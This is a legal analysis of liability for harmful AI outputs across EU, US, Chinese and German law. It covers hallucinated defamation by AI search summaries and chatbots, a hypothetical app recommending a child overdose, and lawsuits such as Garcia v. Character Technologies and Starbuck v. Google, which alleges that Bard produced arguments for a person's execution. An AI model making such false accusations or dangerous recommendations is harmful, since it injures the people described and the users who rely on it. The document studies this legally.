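The Court of Justice had already considered printed advice in the Krone case of June 2021. A column on herbal remedies in an Austrian newspaper recommended a poultice of grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and advised leaving it on for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader left the poultice on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. She sued the publisher for €4,400, and Austria's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the newspaper was a defective product.

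The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The 1985 directive covered products, not services, and the Court treated the advice as a service unconnected with the printed newspaper because it did not concern the presentation or use of the newspaper itself. The reader could still sue on other grounds, such as fault.

A chatbot provider would say that its case is the same as Krone, with the app as the newspaper and the answer as the column. The software ran and displayed the text correctly, and the child was hurt by the content of a sentence that a parent chose to follow. The new directive still does not apply to services as such, and the legislature wrote the exclusion of information into the recitals three years after Krone, which suggests that it wanted to keep the Court's distinction. The provider could also appeal to free expression, because if every sentence a machine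 generates is a potential product defect, a chatbot that explains history or summarises a novel carries a liability that no publisher has.

The claimant can reply that the newspaper's publisher passed on what a human author had written, and that the newspaper's quality as a product did not depend on whether the column was correct. The app computed the wrong dose itself, and computing answers is what it is for. The European Parliament and Council justified including software on the ground that it can cause damage "through its execution", which describes this event rather well.

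Other recitals support the claimant. Traffic data streamed to a navigation system is information, yet it counts as a component of that system. A health monitoring service that relies on a device's sensors also counts as a component. A digital design file for a 3D printer is a product because it controls a machine. These examples all involve a physical object, so they are slightly weaker support for a claim about an app that only displays text. But if the rules excluded any output that took the form of information, they would also exclude software that reads X-rays and reports to a doctor. It is hard to believe the legislature intended that when it named AI systems as products.

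The Court of Justice has not ruled on whether the new directive covers wrong advice from an AI system. Recitals guide the interpretation of articles but can't override them, and the definition of a product in Article 4 contains no exception for information. The claimant's argument looks strongest for a tool with a narrow function, such as a dose calculator, whose users act on its output without weighing it. It is weakest for a general chatbot asked for an opinion. A general chatbot asked for a dose falls between the two, and national courts may well disagree about it until one refers a case to the Court of Justice.

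### What the withdrawn directive would have added

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, a companion to the product rules for fault-based claims under national law. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The proposal would have given claimants two procedural tools, without imposing strict liability or a general presumption of fault. First, a court could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system and, if the defendant refused, would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care. Second, a court could have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the system's output if the claimant showed that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and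 that the output had caused the loss. For systems that were not high-risk, this second presumption would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

These tools would have mattered most for the losses that the product directive excludes. If the man in the conviction case could show that the provider had skipped a legally required check, he would still have to prove that the check would have prevented this particular false sentence, which is close to impossible with a model whose output varies. Under the presumption, he would not have had to prove this. Without it, his chances depend on how much proof his country's courts require.

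### American law: the mushroom guide and the chatbot

American courts faced the problem of dangerous information much earlier. In 1988 two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* when they went picking wild mushrooms. They ate what they had picked, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, G.P. Putnam's Sons, which had bought copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the book.

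In 1991, a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher in Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons. It held that strict product liability was designed for tangible things, and that extending it to the ideas in a book could discourage people from sharing them. It also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of what it publishes.

The court distinguished earlier decisions that treated aeronautical charts as products. It reasoned that pilots use a chart as a technical tool, much like a compass, while the mushroom guide was more like a book on how to use a compass. It also mentioned in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product. When a parent asks a health app for a dose, the app resembles the chart more than the mushroom guide, because the parent wants a number and will act on it at once.

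Garcia v. Character Technologies applied product law to a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI app and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024, following months of conversations with the app's characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of the claims. She accepted the app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and the way the characters imitated real people. She declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She also allowed the claim that Google had supplied a component to proceed.

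The case had nothing to do with false information, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any judgment on the merits or review by an appeals court. The ruling's distinction between content and design still affects hallucination claims, because a lawyer will now describe the defect as a flaw in the design rather than as the false sentence. For example, a lawyer would argue that an app had no check against the published dose table, which sounds like design, rather than that it gave the wrong dose, which sounds like content. A similar focus on design worked against Meta in March 2026, when, as Zhao recounts, a California jury found the company negligent in designing Instagram and liable for harm to a young user.

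Design defect claims are less strict than the name "strict liability" implies. In many US states, the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Courts therefore still consider much of what they would when judging the company's care, although they look at how the product could have been designed rather than what the company's staff knew.

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. It would settle whether a chatbot is a product, but a court would still have to decide whether a false answer is a defect. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Unless both chambers pass it, it lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

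### China's rule on AI products

Chinese law also has strict liability for products. Under the Civil Code, a producer is liable for the damage its defective product causes, and the victim may claim from the seller instead. The Product Quality Law defines a product as something processed or manufactured for sale, and a defect as an unreasonable danger to people or property or a failure to meet mandatory safety standards.

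The Supreme People's Court says its Opinions address, among other matters, the definition of AI products and the identification of their defects. In Legal Daily, Sun Haoliang describes the test for a defect as an overall assessment of the product's nature and purpose, its capacity for autonomous learning and how far the user controls it. Article 7 of the EU directive includes factors similar to the first two. It does not name user control, a factor that could favour a claimant, since a user who can't steer a system can't prevent its errors.

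The Opinions are most specific about cars. National Business Daily's *“临危甩锅”成历史* (2026) reports that courts should uphold product claims against a manufacturer or seller if a vehicle defect causes an accident. If the defect combines with a driver's mistake, the victim can claim from both. Courts may also require whoever controls the vehicle's data to supply complete records of what the driving system did. The headline refers to systems that hand control back to the driver one second before a crash.

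A dose app similarly leaves the last decision to the parent. In Sun's view, however, generative AI stays under fault liability even in high-risk medical and financial uses, with a higher duty of care for the provider. On that reading, liability depends largely on whether the AI is part of a physical device. An infusion pump that miscalculates a dose falls under strict liability, while an app that shows a parent the same wrong number does not.

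*人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, a Chinese law article on reforming the rules, argues that an AI product need not be tangible and that the information a system generates could itself become a product. It would separate products from services type by type. It also proposes limiting the development-risk defence according to how risky the system is, and argues that open-source software needs no special defence, although the EU made an exception for it. To adopt these proposals, the legislature would have to revise the Product Quality Law and draft an AI statute together.

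### The dose case in three systems

Assume the parent typed in the child's age and weight, the app recommended a dose several times too high, and the child spent a week in hospital. The parent kept a screenshot. The company behind the app had licensed the model from a developer.

If the app came onto the EU market in 2027, the child is the injured person and claims through the parents. The app company is the manufacturer because it sells the app under its own name. The model's developer may also be liable as the maker of a component, in which case the child can claim the full amount from either company. The app company will cite Krone and argue that the dose is information. The parents will reply that the app calculated the dose from the data they typed in. They can also cite the 2017 Snitem ruling, in which the Court of Justice held that software using a patient's own data to detect excessive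 doses can be a medical device. If this app is also a medical device, it has to meet mandatory safety requirements, and if it breached them, the court would presume the defect.

If the court accepts that the directive covers the app, the rest of the claim is fairly easy. A health app for families has to give safe doses for children. Advising an overdose in ordinary use looks much like an obvious malfunction, and liver damage is typically consistent with an overdose of paracetamol. The company can't exclude its liability in the terms of use. It may argue that the parent should have read the leaflet in the box, but Article 13 allows a reduction only for the fault of the injured person or of someone for whom that person is responsible, and a small child is not responsible for a parent. The parent's mistake would then count as a third party's and would not reduce what the company owes the child.

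In the United States the outcome depends on the state. The parents would plead design defect, failure to warn and negligence together. They would present the app as a tool, like the aeronautical chart, and argue that it should have looked up doses in a published table, a safeguard that is cheap and already exists. The company would cite Winter and the First Amendment, and perhaps Section 230. If the case survives the motion to dismiss, the parents can demand internal documents and question employees under oath before trial, powers that European claimants have traditionally lacked. Test results on dose questions would probably decide the case. A jury might also assign part of the fault to the parent, which in some states reduces what the company pays.

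A Chinese court would probably begin with Article 1165(1), given Sun's reading and the Hangzhou court's view that a chatbot is a service. The parents would have to prove fault, but they would not face the obstacle of pure economic loss, because bodily injury violates a protected right. They would point to the higher standard for healthcare, to any missing warning next to the dose, and to the fact that checking the dose against a pharmacist's table would have caught the error. Their burden of proof is lighter than it sounds because, according to Sun, the court may presume that a party's claim is true if the other side controls electronic data and refuses without good reason to hand it over. The parents could argue in the alternative that a narrow health app is an AI product. No statute rules that out, and a judge who accepted the argument would not need to find fault, but few trial judges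 are likely to be the first to accept it when the Supreme People's Court has urged caution on the point.

The child's claim is therefore strongest in the EU if the court treats the wrong dose as a malfunction of the app. If the court follows Krone instead, the claim is weakest there, because the parents would have to rely on national fault law without the presumptions that the Commission proposed and then withdrew. In China and the United States the classification matters less, because evidence that the company could have checked the dose against a table supports a fault claim almost as well as a product claim.

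## Whose statement it is: German rulings on AI search summaries

The man in the conviction case cannot recover under the product rules, because they do not cover damage to reputation. In Germany he can rely on his personality rights instead. The strength of his claim depends on whether the false sentence counts as the search company's own statement or as someone else's content that the company passed on.

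### Own statements and passed-on content

A newspaper is liable for a false accusation that it prints as its own statement, but a company that stores or links to other people's accusations usually is not, at least until someone tells it about them. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation on online intermediaries, contains the main safe harbour of this kind. Under Article 6, a hosting service is not liable for information that a user supplied and asked it to store, as long as it does not know the information is illegal and acts promptly once it does.

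The Act leaves open which of its categories a search engine belongs to, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave search engines similar protection in 2018. It reasoned that people could not make sensible use of the internet without them, and that an operator has no contact with the people who write the pages it lists. The operator therefore has to act only after a specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. In 2013 the same court had treated the search terms that autocomplete suggests as Google's own, because Google's program forms the word combinations, but it still required Google to act only once it knew of a possible violation.

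The think tank ORF Middle East notes that the safe harbour assumes the intermediary is not the author of the unlawful statement. That assumption is doubtful for an AI summary, because the company's own system composes the text. American lawyers argue over a similar distinction under Section 230, and Chinese judges apply their safe harbour to AI providers by analogy. German courts have now ruled several times on whose statement an AI summary is.

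### Two publishers and the word "scam"

An early German ruling on AI Overviews did not decide whose statement a summary is. A group of doctors objected to a summary stating that penis enlargement surgeons sever a hidden part of the penis and move it outwards. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the doctors relied on antitrust law and the EU's Digital Markets Act, and complained of losing visitors to their websites. On 10 September 2025 the Frankfurt Regional Court rejected the application because the summary, read as a whole, was not false. PPC Land reports that the judges nevertheless thought a false overview could be an unlawful abuse of Google's dominant position. That theory helps businesses that compete for clicks, but is of little use to a private person whose reputation has suffered.

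The Munich case was about reputation. The claimants were a publishing house, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and one of its companies, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". In January 2026, searches with that word twice produced an AI Overview that began with "yes". The texts described subscription traps, demands for money that customers had already paid, and frequent name changes to avoid identification. One of them also alleged that the shop billed customers for services such as company listings based on phone calls that never took place. Both included advice for customers.

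The system had confused the publishers with other businesses. Its leading source, a law firm's warning about one of those businesses, did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. Google's overviews eventually changed to expressly warn readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious companies.

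The judgment, LG München I (2026), is dated 28 May 2026 ("LG" stands for Landgericht, a regional court). *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) placed the ruling on Friday 12 June, as did ASIS International, an association for security professionals. But The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) had already carried Google's response on 11 June.

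The court ordered Google to stop making eight allegations about the publishing house and seven about the other company. It refused two further requests from each. One concerned an allegation that they cooperated with a debt collector. The court did not consider this damaging in itself, so the companies had to prove it false, and they had not done so. The other concerned an allegation that did not appear in either overview.

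Google had to show that the damaging factual allegations were true. It submitted bad reviews from customers who complained of undelivered subscriptions and unjustified payment demands. The court held that reviews by unknown people did not establish the facts, and that Google had made the complaints its own by rewording them as assertions. Under this part of the ruling, a provider may be liable for a summary that states other people's unproven complaints as fact, even if those complaints really are online and were not hallucinated.

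### An injunction that needs no fault

The Munich order is a preliminary injunction, which a court can grant quickly on limited evidence such as a sworn statement. The publishers used a sworn statement to show that they had no connection with the other businesses. Under sections 1004 and 823 of the German Civil Code, anyone whose personality rights are infringed may demand that the "disturber" (Störer) stop, even if the disturber is not at fault. A direct disturber causes the infringement by its own conduct, while an indirect disturber deliberately contributes to an infringement by someone else.

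The claim requires a risk of repetition. Google argued that this risk had gone because the allegations no longer appeared. The court disagreed because the system might generate them again and Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if it did. The court can fine Google up to €250,000 for each breach of the order and can also order its managers detained for up to six months.

To get damages under section 823, however, the claimant must prove intent or negligence, as well as a loss that the infringement caused. In the conviction case, the man could have the false sentence stopped without proving anything about the search company's safeguards. To recover his lost salary, he would have to show that the company had been careless and that the employer would otherwise have hired him. An ignored complaint would be good evidence of carelessness, but only for harm that came later, and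 the employer may well have read the summary before the man knew it existed.

This explains much of the apparent conflict with the campus ruling in Hangzhou. Mr Liang sued for damages, so the court had to consider whether the company had taken reasonable care, while the publishers in Munich only wanted Google to stop.

The safe harbour could have given Google only limited protection, because Article 6(4) of the Digital Services Act leaves national courts free to order a service to end an infringement, as the Munich judges noted. For an injunction, whose statement it is matters mainly because it affects when the company has to act. The company can wait for a notice of an obvious violation if the statement is someone else's, but if the statement is its own, it is in principle already a disturber when the text appears.

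### The argument for attribution, and Google's objections

The Munich court began with the form of the text. Google argued that an overview is just another way to present search results, and that users can see from the links that the information comes from other websites. The judges found that the system had written an answer in its own words and order, from the opening "yes" through a list of the scam's typical features to the advice at the end. None of the linked pages had that structure.

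The overview also contained statements found in none of its sources, and no linked page connected the publishers with the other businesses. Google told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information on the web, but that defence is hard to sustain when the first source cited is about another company.

These two points have different consequences for accuracy. If invented content were the only ground for attribution, providers would have a strong reason to keep their summaries faithful to the sources, because doing so could avoid liability as a direct disturber. If the form of the text is enough, a faithful summary may also count as the provider's own statement. The law firm SKW Schwarz takes this broader reading of the ruling in *KI Flash* (2026), saying that independent processing of search results can suffice, even without pure fiction. A faithful provider would still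 have the practical advantage of evidence for what its system had written.

The court attributed the text to Google because Google had introduced the AI system, offered it to the public, and alone had influence over its algorithms. Google argued that the process was automatic and used other people's information. Chinese lawyers disagree on a similar question, whether control over a model amounts to control over a particular answer. Control over the system seems a sufficient basis for an injunction, because the order assigns no blame to Google for the sentence and nobody else can stop it.

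The court then compared Google's position with that of an ordinary search engine. Google argued that the complaint had not revealed an obvious violation, since it could not know whether the publishers had dealings with the other companies. The judges said Google did not need to know this, because it could have compared the overview with the pages underneath it without contacting anyone. The comparison would have been short, as the law firm's article never named the publishers.

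Search engines were spared in 2018 because people needed them, and the court found that this reason did not apply to Google's AI overview. People can already navigate the web with links, so they do not need the overview. Vetrugno (*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs, 2026) describes the privilege as falling away once the service is not indispensable. Google's lawyers argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence. The court's point would be weaker if enough people came to depend on AI answers in place of links, although their dependence would not change who wrote the sentence.

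Finally, the judges considered who else the publishers could sue. The websites had not made the allegations, so no claim against them would succeed. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, people harmed by false statements that take some investigation to disprove would have no effective remedy. This is a strong argument for imposing some duty on Google, but on its own it would justify a duty to investigate after a complaint just as well as direct liability from the outset.

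The court clearly rejected limiting the duty to obvious violations, but it left open the milder rule that a provider must check the content only after a notice. It did not have to decide this because the publishers had given notice twice. A provider that corrects a false overview promptly after the first complaint therefore cannot be sure how a Munich court would treat it.

### Links, warnings and free speech

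Google also argued that users could click on the links and compare, and that they generally know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that a person who makes a false statement remains liable even if readers could disprove it with more research.

The judges relied on older cases about people who read only the front page of a newspaper. A headline that makes sense by itself can infringe someone's rights even if the article inside corrects it, and courts have applied the same rule to short teasers online. The overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. A menu beside it opened information about the source, but this did not change the outcome. The court added that overviews would lose much of their claimed benefit if users had to check every link.

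The court accepted that Google can in principle invoke freedom of expression, but gave that interest little weight because an algorithm produced the text, which did not express anyone's conviction. ASIS International overstates the ruling when it reports that the court denied free speech protection to AI statements altogether. The court classified some of the allegations, such as the one about dubious business practices, as opinions, which German law protects even when they are harsh or unreasonable. But these opinions rested on false facts, which also weighed against Google. An AI-generated opinion based on accurate facts could still be lawful.

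ASIS International reported that Google had announced an appeal, but Google said in its published statement that it was reviewing the decision, which was not yet final. An appeal would go to the Higher Regional Court in Munich and end there, because German procedure does not allow preliminary injunction cases to reach the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court. One side would have to bring full proceedings to get a ruling from that court.

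### A different answer in Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, another German court took a different view of AI search. The claimant in LG Berlin II (2026) sells branded perfumes. Users who asked Google for "scent twins" of those perfumes received lists of cheaper imitations, with links to the sellers. The lists appeared both in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, a separate part of Google's search where users can ask an AI system questions and follow-up questions. The perfume company argued that Google was using its trademarks.

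The court rejected the claim. Under EU trademark law, a company uses a mark only if it has some control over the use and the mark appears in its own commercial communication. The judges found that a reasonably attentive user would see the AI texts as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to create its own content. They thought this would hold even if the texts did not expressly cite their sources. They also found that Google had no decisive influence over the content, which depended on what third parties had published.

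The outcomes are compatible. The perfume case was about trademarks, and the company did not allege an invented fact. It also told the court that it was not complaining about a failure to act after notice. SKW Schwarz sees no necessary contradiction between the rulings, since both courts asked whether the output looked like a search format or an independent statement.

The reasons are harder to reconcile. The Munich judges thought that Google controls the content because it controls the algorithms, while the Berlin judges thought that it does not, because the algorithms follow other people's pages. The courts also disagreed about what an ordinary user believes when reading the same kind of box, and neither judgment cites a survey of users. But if the linked pages do not contain the statement, third parties' information cannot have determined it, which gives a claimant suing over a hallucination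 a good answer to the Berlin reasoning.

### The doctor in Aachen

The Aachen Regional Court dealt with that kind of error. On 28 August 2026 a colleague told a doctor, until recently a professor and head of department at a university hospital, what AI Mode generated when someone searched for his name and "Freistellung" (suspension from work). According to Schebitz (2026), in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*, the text stated that he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and left with a six-figure settlement. All of this was about another former senior employee of the same hospital. The newspaper articles that the system linked as sources did not name the doctor.

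He asked Google to delete the text that same day, but Google told him it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September had no effect either. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the court prohibited three versions of the text on 24 September. The court relied expressly on the Munich judgment and held that Google was responsible for the answers because it provided the AI search.

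The judges thought that Google could easily have checked the statements by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which they believed would have found the statements false. That check is risky because a model that tends to agree with users might also accept a complaint about a true report. A model may also fail to correct a false statement, as the app in Mr Liang's case did when he first objected. Comparing the answer with the linked articles would have been more reliable, and quick, since they did not name the doctor.

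Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, says the Munich and Aachen courts regard AI answers as the platform's own speech. That is a fair summary of the direction of the rulings, but the Aachen judges also emphasised that Google knew of the error and had refused to act, so their order does not establish what Google would have owed the doctor before he complained. Pfitzer also mentions a comparable decision about Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

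The Aachen order is the closest precedent for the man in the conviction case. The doctor got an injunction less than four weeks after discovering the statement, without having to prove how the system worked. He did not obtain compensation, which he would have to claim separately.

### Chatbots that cite no sources

Many chatbot answers come without links. The model may have answered from its training alone, so nobody can tell which texts contributed to the answer. Most of the Munich reasoning applies to such an answer at least as well as to a search summary, because the system composes the text, the provider chooses and runs the system, and the victim has no website to sue. The Berlin objection mostly does not apply, because the user is not looking at search results.

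The Munich court relied on Google being able to compare the overview with its sources, which a provider cannot do if its system consulted none. The provider could run a search after a complaint, but if the person is obscure, the search may neither confirm nor refute the statement. Providers might argue that it is therefore unreasonable to expect them to check. A court could answer that a company chooses to give up the means of checking accusations when it lets its system make them without any source.

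The safe harbour does not fit such an answer well, since Article 6 covers information that a user supplied and the accusation comes from the system. If the user typed the false accusation into the prompt and asked the chatbot to polish it, the provider could argue with some justification that the content was the user's.

A ruling by the Higher Regional Court in Hamm on 12 May 2026 supports attributing an AI system's statements to its operator outside search. A cosmetic surgery clinic used a chatbot on its website to book appointments and answer questions. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that the chatbot, when asked about the two managing directors, described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery and in aesthetic medicine. They did not hold those titles, and the court ordered the clinic to stop.

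The clinic argued that the false answers were not part of its own business conduct. According to the law firm CMS, the court held that the clinic would be responsible even if it had programmed the chatbot only with correct data. In this respect, the decision goes further than the Munich ruling.

The clinic, however, was a deployer advertising its own doctors, and customers take what they read on a clinic's website as coming from the clinic. The company behind a general chatbot has no such connection with the people its system describes. The Hamm ruling still helps the shop's customer in the refund case, because her claim also concerns what a business's own chatbot told her about that business. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, because the questions of attribution were new. If the clinic appeals, the Federal Court could address AI attribution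 in this case before it hears one about a search summary.

### Courts in other EU countries

The own-statement approach comes from German courts, mostly trial courts, and it is unclear whether courts elsewhere in the EU will adopt it. The Digital Services Act is the same in every member state, but national law decides whose statement a text is and whether a victim can obtain an injunction without proving fault. Member states can also differ on which country's law applies, because the EU regulation that normally decides this for tort claims excludes violations of personality rights. The Munich court therefore used a German rule that lets the victim choose the law of the place where the harm occurred.

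The EU Court of Justice could settle part of the question by deciding whether AI-generated text can ever count as user-supplied information under Article 6. A national court would first have to refer the point, but the Munich judges decided it themselves.

Their order may have effects abroad in the meantime. Google asked the court to limit the injunction to Germany, but the court refused, reasoning that other member states have to recognise its judgment under the EU's rules on civil jurisdiction. A company with customers across the EU may therefore have to follow the Munich court's ruling on a particular sentence in countries whose own courts have never considered the question.

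## Defamation in the United States: falsity, fault and immunity

The publishers in Munich got an order against Google without proving that it was careless. American courts rarely forbid a statement in advance, because they regard such orders as close to censorship. A defamation suit in the United States is therefore mainly a claim for damages, and the plaintiff must prove fault to receive them.

### What the plaintiff has to prove

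The details vary by state, but a plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact about them, communicated it to someone else, was at fault in doing so, and caused harm. Judges developed these requirements for human speakers, and each is awkward to apply when no person wrote the statement.

A statement counts as factual only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. AEI, a think tank, gives the example of the preacher Jerry Falwell, who lost a libel claim over an obscene parody in *Hustler* magazine because nobody would have read it as a report about him. Readers don't take a chatbot's answer as a joke, but providers argue that people who have seen the warnings don't take it as fact either. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), Google made this argument about AI Overviews to a federal judge in Illinois in January 2026. The argument is awkward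 for Google because it places the overviews above all its other search results.

The second requirement, publication, is met if the statement reaches one person other than its subject. A newspaper gives every reader the same words, and a plaintiff can bring a copy to court, but a chatbot answers one user at a time and its wording varies. The person it describes often finds the false answer by typing in their own name. If nobody else has read it, it can't have lowered anyone else's opinion of them. The provider has the record of who else received it on its servers.

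The degree of fault required depends on the plaintiff. A private person usually has to prove negligence. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, public officials, and later public figures, have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Despite the term, ill will is not required. The Supreme Court has since explained recklessness as having serious doubts about the statement and making it anyway. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of actual malice, a higher standard than in most civil cases. A limited-purpose public figure, someone prominent in a particular controversy, must meet the same test for statements related to it.

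If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff has to show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. At a newspaper those people are the reporter and the editor, but nobody at an AI company reads the system's statement before the user does.

Many states presume harm from the most serious accusations, such as that someone committed a crime. But if the statement concerns a matter of public concern, the Constitution allows presumed damages only to plaintiffs who prove actual malice. Other plaintiffs need evidence of a loss, so they may have to find a reader who acted on the AI system's answer. This can be difficult because, for example, an employer who rejects an applicant seldom explains why.

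### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights and was a media spokesman for the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. In 2023 Fred Riehl, a journalist on the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the foundation. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, according to the ABA Journal. After more requests, it generated a summary in which someone accused Walters of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Nobody had accused him of this, and he was not a party to the lawsuit. Riehl was suspicious, found within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and never published it.

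Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia in June 2023. The court refused to dismiss the case at the start and did not explain why, according to *Defamation in the AI Age* by the media lawyer Lambert (2025). On 19 May 2025, after the parties had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three independent grounds, ruling that the evidence left nothing for a jury to decide.

The judge's first reason was that the answer did not communicate a defamatory meaning. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes much of her reasoning. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up and had seen repeated warnings. The lawsuit he had asked about was also more recent than the model's information. A reasonable user in his position would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it, and Riehl himself had not believed it.

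The second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, because it knew the system would state falsehoods. Judge Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, since OpenAI would have been liable however much care it took. To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he had none. OpenAI's expert had testified that the company's efforts against hallucination were "industry-leading", and Walters did not call an expert to contradict this. Judge Cason also classified Walters as a limited-purpose public figure and found no actual malice.

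The third ground was that Walters could not recover damages. He admitted in his deposition that the answer had not harmed him, which ruled out actual damages and rebutted any presumption of harm. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

AEI sees a useful incentive in the ruling on fault, because other providers can protect themselves by making similar efforts to reduce errors. Goldman, a law professor, is more doubtful, because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard against which a court will judge it, while smaller companies may struggle to keep up. The standard has much the same weakness as the Hangzhou court's market average. The description "industry-leading" also came from a witness whom OpenAI had hired, and nobody tested it.

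### What would change on other facts

Judge Cason's first ground depended heavily on what Riehl himself knew. The employer in the conviction case has no special reason to doubt a search summary and never checks it. The summary covers a period the system can search, so the employer can't detect the error from a gap in the system's information. A provider would still point to its warnings, but Judge Cason relied on them together with Riehl's own knowledge. Goldman observes that if warnings alone were sufficient, this kind of lawsuit would be over.

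The finding on actual malice would not matter either, because the man in the conviction case is a private person. On negligence, Walters lost for lack of evidence, which a better-prepared plaintiff could supply. An expert might testify, for example, that competitors check every criminal accusation in a summary against the linked page before showing it. The court's reasoning that releasing a model known to make mistakes is not negligent in itself would help providers in almost any case, but it comes from a single trial court, whose decisions bind no other court.

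The damages ground would no longer apply if the man could prove why he lost the job. Lambert lists other facts that could change the result, such as an answer that reaches many people, a reader who believes it, or a plaintiff who has complained to the company. Plaintiffs in later cases have alleged all of these.

### Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

Some early claims ended before a judge could rule on them. Jeffery Battle, a technologist, sued Microsoft for $25 million in 2023 because Bing had confused him with a convicted terrorist named Jeffrey Battle. The court sent the dispute to private arbitration.

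In April 2025 Robby Starbuck, an activist against corporate diversity policies, sued Meta in Delaware because its chatbot had falsely placed him at the 6 January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. They settled that August, and Starbuck went on to advise Meta on AI bias. The settlement set no precedent and gives little indication of how a court would have ruled.

He sued Google in the same court in October 2025. By his account, Google's chatbot Bard generated arguments for his execution in December 2023 and falsely connected him with the white supremacist Richard Spencer. He complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and corresponded with a Google employee, who wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received further letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

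The lawsuit concerns 22 statements that Starbuck says Google's AI tools generated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include invented accusations of sexual assault, an invented criminal record and a shooting that never happened. He also alleges that the tools invented sources for them. Google has not argued that any of the statements is true. Its spokesman said that the claims mostly concerned Bard errors the company had "addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, but the alleged statements date from 2025. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) also describes the case as one about Bard, but Starbuck is using the Bard episode only as evidence of what Google knew.

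Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the suit on 24 July 2026 (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). She emphasised how little a plaintiff has to show at this stage in Delaware, where the judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether the plaintiff could possibly succeed. Federal courts set a somewhat higher standard, requiring that success be plausible.

Google argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication because he had not identified anyone who received the 22 statements. Judge Adams thought Starbuck had done enough by describing two people who approached him in 2025 about things Google's AI had told them, and by alleging that his children and colleagues had also seen false statements. Starbuck did not have to name the two people yet, though his lawyer conceded that they would eventually have to testify.

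Google relied on *Walters* to argue that, given its warnings, nobody could reasonably have believed the statements. The judge replied that the Georgia court had decided after seeing the evidence, whereas she did not know which warnings appeared to whom. She added that Delaware law does not require a plaintiff to show that a reader actually believed the statement. One of OpenAI's winning points in Georgia would therefore have failed in Delaware.

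On actual malice, the judge relied on the alleged notices to Google, the invented sources, and an alleged confession by the chatbot. On damages, Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not presume harm. The judge held that Starbuck's fear of an attack on his family was enough under that law.

Judge Adams did not decide whether an AI system's output can be defamatory, because Google had accepted for the purposes of this motion that it can. The ruling lets the case proceed to discovery, when Starbuck can demand evidence from Google's files and staff. Mr Liang had no comparable way to obtain internal evidence from the company he sued in Hangzhou.

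### A chatbot's account of its own maker

Starbuck's complaint quotes two answers that Google's AI generated about itself. One gave 2,843,917 as the number of users who had received false statements about him. The other described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Starbuck treats the second answer as evidence that Google harmed him on purpose.

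Google objected that he could hardly ask the court to believe these answers when his whole case is that the system makes things up about him. Judge Adams thought the system might be able to count its users and might have information about how Google designed it. She called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before discovery.

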